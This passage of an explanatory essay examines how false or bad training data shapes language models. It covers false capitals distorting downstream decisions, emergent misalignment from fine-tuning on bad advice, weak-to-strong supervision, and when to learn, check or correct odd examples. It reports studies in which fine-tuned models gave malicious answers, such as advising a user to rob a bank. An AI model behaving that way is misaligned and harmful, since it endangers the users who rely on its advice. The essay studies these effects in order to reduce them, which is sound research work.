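The experiment is weaker evidence about a lone clerical mistake, because even 0.001 percent of a trillion tokens is 10 million tokens, or thousands of pages that all mislead in the same direction. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found in controlled tests that models have more trouble rejecting false text when it is internally consistent than when the errors are scattered. A faulty guideline copied by ten hospitals should therefore do more damage than ten unrelated mistakes.

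Alber and colleagues also built a program that compares a model's statements with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful output, and about 81 percent of what it flagged was harmful. Such a program might also flag a correct but rare rule that is missing from the database.

### From a false fact to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how learning false facts affects decisions that depend on them. They trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per fact. They trained matched copies of the models on true statements. A simple program then played a game in which it had to pick a country's capital from eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of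 four named cities.

In direct tests of the facts, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matched truthful models, but its accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. With Gemma 2 9B, the model that lost the most accuracy, about 16 of the 26 points came from picking cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one. This can happen because the model answers some questions as if Paris were the capital and others as if Berlin were, and the combined answers fit a third city.

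The damage did not extend to general knowledge. One model lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on false capitals, but it lost almost as much after training on true ones, and the 0.31-point difference could be chance. These results fit Feldman's model fairly well if a subpopulation includes every decision that uses the fact.

They also support the claim that errors are hard to fix. Training on the true capitals restored the models' direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem with real Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. The police had charged 24 people over fires that they alleged were deliberate. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the posts said there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts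 and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The models often repeated the story without the false number, so a developer who tested only for the number would have missed the problem.

### Bad advice and general behaviour

Errors can spread much further when there are many of them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Betley and colleagues first found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models trained to write insecure code. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice.

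Wang and colleagues traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model. They call the most important one a "toxic persona" because it is strongest on text such as quotations from immoral characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that imitating such a character makes all the bad answers more likely at once, so training strengthens the character along with the individual answers. One false record among thousands of good ones would do little to strengthen such a character.

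The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment varies between experiments. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75 percent of the code was insecure. At 5 percent, they found no misalignment in their tests, though the toxic persona was already more active.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o. Their graphs show noticeable misalignment in health, finance and law only when more than 75 percent of the data was wrong, and none in code. The paper describes the effects of 10 to 25 percent wrong data as insignificant in one passage but reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers in another, so it is weak evidence for any exact threshold.

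Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, only on bad career advice. About 300 examples, or 5 percent of their set, caused roughly as much misalignment as all 5,900, while 1 percent caused little. Wang and colleagues' 5 percent mixture also contained about 300 bad answers, but it included 5,700 good ones and caused no measurable misalignment. The comparison is loose because the models and subjects differed, but it suggests that good examples counteract bad ones and that the share of bad data matters more than the number.

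Some examples also had more effect than others. When Paulo and colleagues removed the one-fifth of bad-advice examples with the highest estimated influence, the misalignment rate fell from 45 to 40 percent. Removing the one-fifth with the lowest estimated influence raised it to almost 55 percent.

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. This weakens the argument that learned errors are permanent, although Tian and Rizoiu showed that some effects of a false fact can survive correction.

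### Labels from a weaker supervisor

A training set can also be full of mistakes because the person or model that labelled it knows less than the model being trained. Burns and colleagues studied this by training a strong model only on a weaker model's labels. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained by a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The strong model had therefore not copied all of the weaker model's mistakes.

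One group of theories links the student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how much the student's answers differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a leftover term that is small in favourable cases. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement. Other theories lead to similar conclusions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a student that improves because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and some researchers attribute the improvement to stopping training before the student has learned those mistakes.

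This is good evidence for suppression, because the student becomes more accurate by not fitting some of its labels. But the improvement is an average, so it could hide the loss of some odd but correct labels.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows in theory that a student inherits only part of its supervisor's error, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. If two supervisors are equally accurate, the one whose mistakes form a pattern the student can learn would do more harm. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that training a strong model to imitate weaker ones directly can lower its performance towards theirs and damage abilities it already had.

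### A rule for one odd example

A simple rule shows how the spread of errors affects the choice. It is an illustration, and the harm figures are invented. Let q be the chance that the odd example is right, R the harm of not having learned it if it is right, and E the harm of having learned it if it is wrong. Learning the example has an expected harm of (1 − q) × E, and leaving it out has an expected harm of q × R. Learning is better when

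q > E / (E + R)

Suppose that wrongly withholding oxygen is five times as harmful as wrongly giving it. Then E is 5R, and the threshold is 83 percent. If a learned error also spreads to other cases and does three times as much harm, E is 15R and the threshold rises to 94 percent. An example with a 90 percent chance of being right is worth learning at the first threshold but not at the second.

| Chance the example is right (q) | Harm of a learned error (E) | Expected harm if learned | Expected harm if left out | Better choice |
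|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5R | 1.5R | 0.7R | Leave out |
| 90% | 5R | 0.5R | 0.9R | Learn |
| 90% | 15R | 1.5R | 0.9R | Leave out |
| 99% | 15R | 0.15R | 0.99R | Learn |

In the earlier example of clerks' mistakes, the lone "withhold oxygen" record was about 83 percent likely to be right. That probability is almost exactly at the lower threshold and well below the higher one.

Feldman's Theorem 2.4 counts all mistakes equally, which means that E equals R. With two possible answers, the threshold is then 50 percent. With more answers it can be lower, because when the odd example is wrong, the model's usual answer may be wrong too, and learning the example then does no extra harm. The rule becomes

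q × R > p × E

where p is the chance that the usual answer is right. Suppose an unusual drug dose is 60 percent likely to be right, the usual dose is 5 percent likely, and E is 5R. Leaving the example out has an expected harm of 0.6R, and learning it has one of 0.25R, so it is worth learning even though 60 percent is far below 83 percent. This assumes that the two doses are equally harmful when neither is right.

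### Where the rule can fail

A developer may not be able to estimate q. Memorization scores do not help, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, also notes. The estimate has to come from outside the model, for instance from an audit of how often clerks make a particular mistake. In the clerk example, an error rate of one in 2,000 records instead of one in 1,000 would raise q from 83 to 91 percent, and one in 500 would lower it to 71 percent. If E is 5R, the record is worth learning at 91 percent but not at 71 percent. Past error rates are little help with deliberate falsehoods, because an attacker can change the rate.

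The harms are also hard to compare. If E is twice R, the threshold is 67 percent, and if E is 50 times R, it is 98 percent. Both harms depend on how people use the model. R is smaller if the hospital already puts the paraquat guideline in every prompt, and E is smaller if a doctor checks each answer.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that memorizing a rare feature can also help a model handle new combinations of features, so a correct example may be worth more than its own subpopulation implies. If R tripled along with E, the threshold would return to 83 percent. The evidence that errors spread widely comes from training sets with hundreds or thousands of bad examples, so a developer has little reason to triple E for one clerical mistake.

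The rule also assumes that a single example decides what the model learns, but it still holds when this is somewhat uncertain. With the paraquat record's memorization score of 0.88, the expected extra harm and the expected benefit both shrink to 88 percent of their full size, so the threshold stays the same.

The rule fails when examples act together. Suppose a hospital buys 1,000 odd records, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 records will be wrong. If all the records come from one source that is either sound or corrupt, there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 are wrong, which could be enough to change the model's behaviour on other subjects. The rule gives the same answer in both situations when applied record by record, so the developer should judge the source as a whole, using the harm that the entire batch could do.

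Differential privacy and pruning do not let developers decide record by record what a model learns, so developers considering these methods have to compare the total harm from learned errors with the total harm from missed exceptions.

### When to check instead

Compared with guessing, a check that always reveals the truth is worth up to the smaller of q × R and (1 − q) × E. In the table, when q is 90 percent, that is 0.5R if E is 5R and 0.9R if E is 15R. The check is worth most when q is at the threshold, because the two choices are then equally good on average. When q is 99 percent and E is 15R, it is worth only 0.15R.

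An imperfect check can still prevent most of the expected harm. Suppose a reviewer is right 95 percent of the time on both true and false examples. With q at 90 percent and E at 5R, following the reviewer's decision reduces the expected harm from 0.5R to 0.07R. For a medical instruction that could kill someone, that reduction is worth far more than a few minutes of a toxicologist's time. If there are too many odd records to review, the developer can start with those where a check would prevent the most harm.

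A check can also supply the right answer, which may be better than deleting the error. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. Epifano then deleted some of the bad answers, or had another language model replace them with correct ones, and trained the model again.

| Bad answers changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
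|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correction also improved the model's medical advice, which another language model scored on a 100-point scale. With a quarter of the bad answers corrected, the advice scored 12.9 points higher than after deletion. Scores on standard medical benchmarks barely differed.

The share of bad data cannot fully explain why correction worked better than deletion. Deleting half of the bad answers left 33 percent of the data bad, while correcting a quarter of them left 37.5 percent bad, yet correction led to less misalignment. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and then adding correct answers to new medical questions lowered the misalignment rate to 23.1 percent, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction.

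Epifano knew in advance which answers were bad, and an attempt to find them automatically had failed. Nearly all the replacements were sound. The experiment included no rare correct advice that looked wrong, so it did not measure the harm of "correcting" a true exception such as the paraquat rule.
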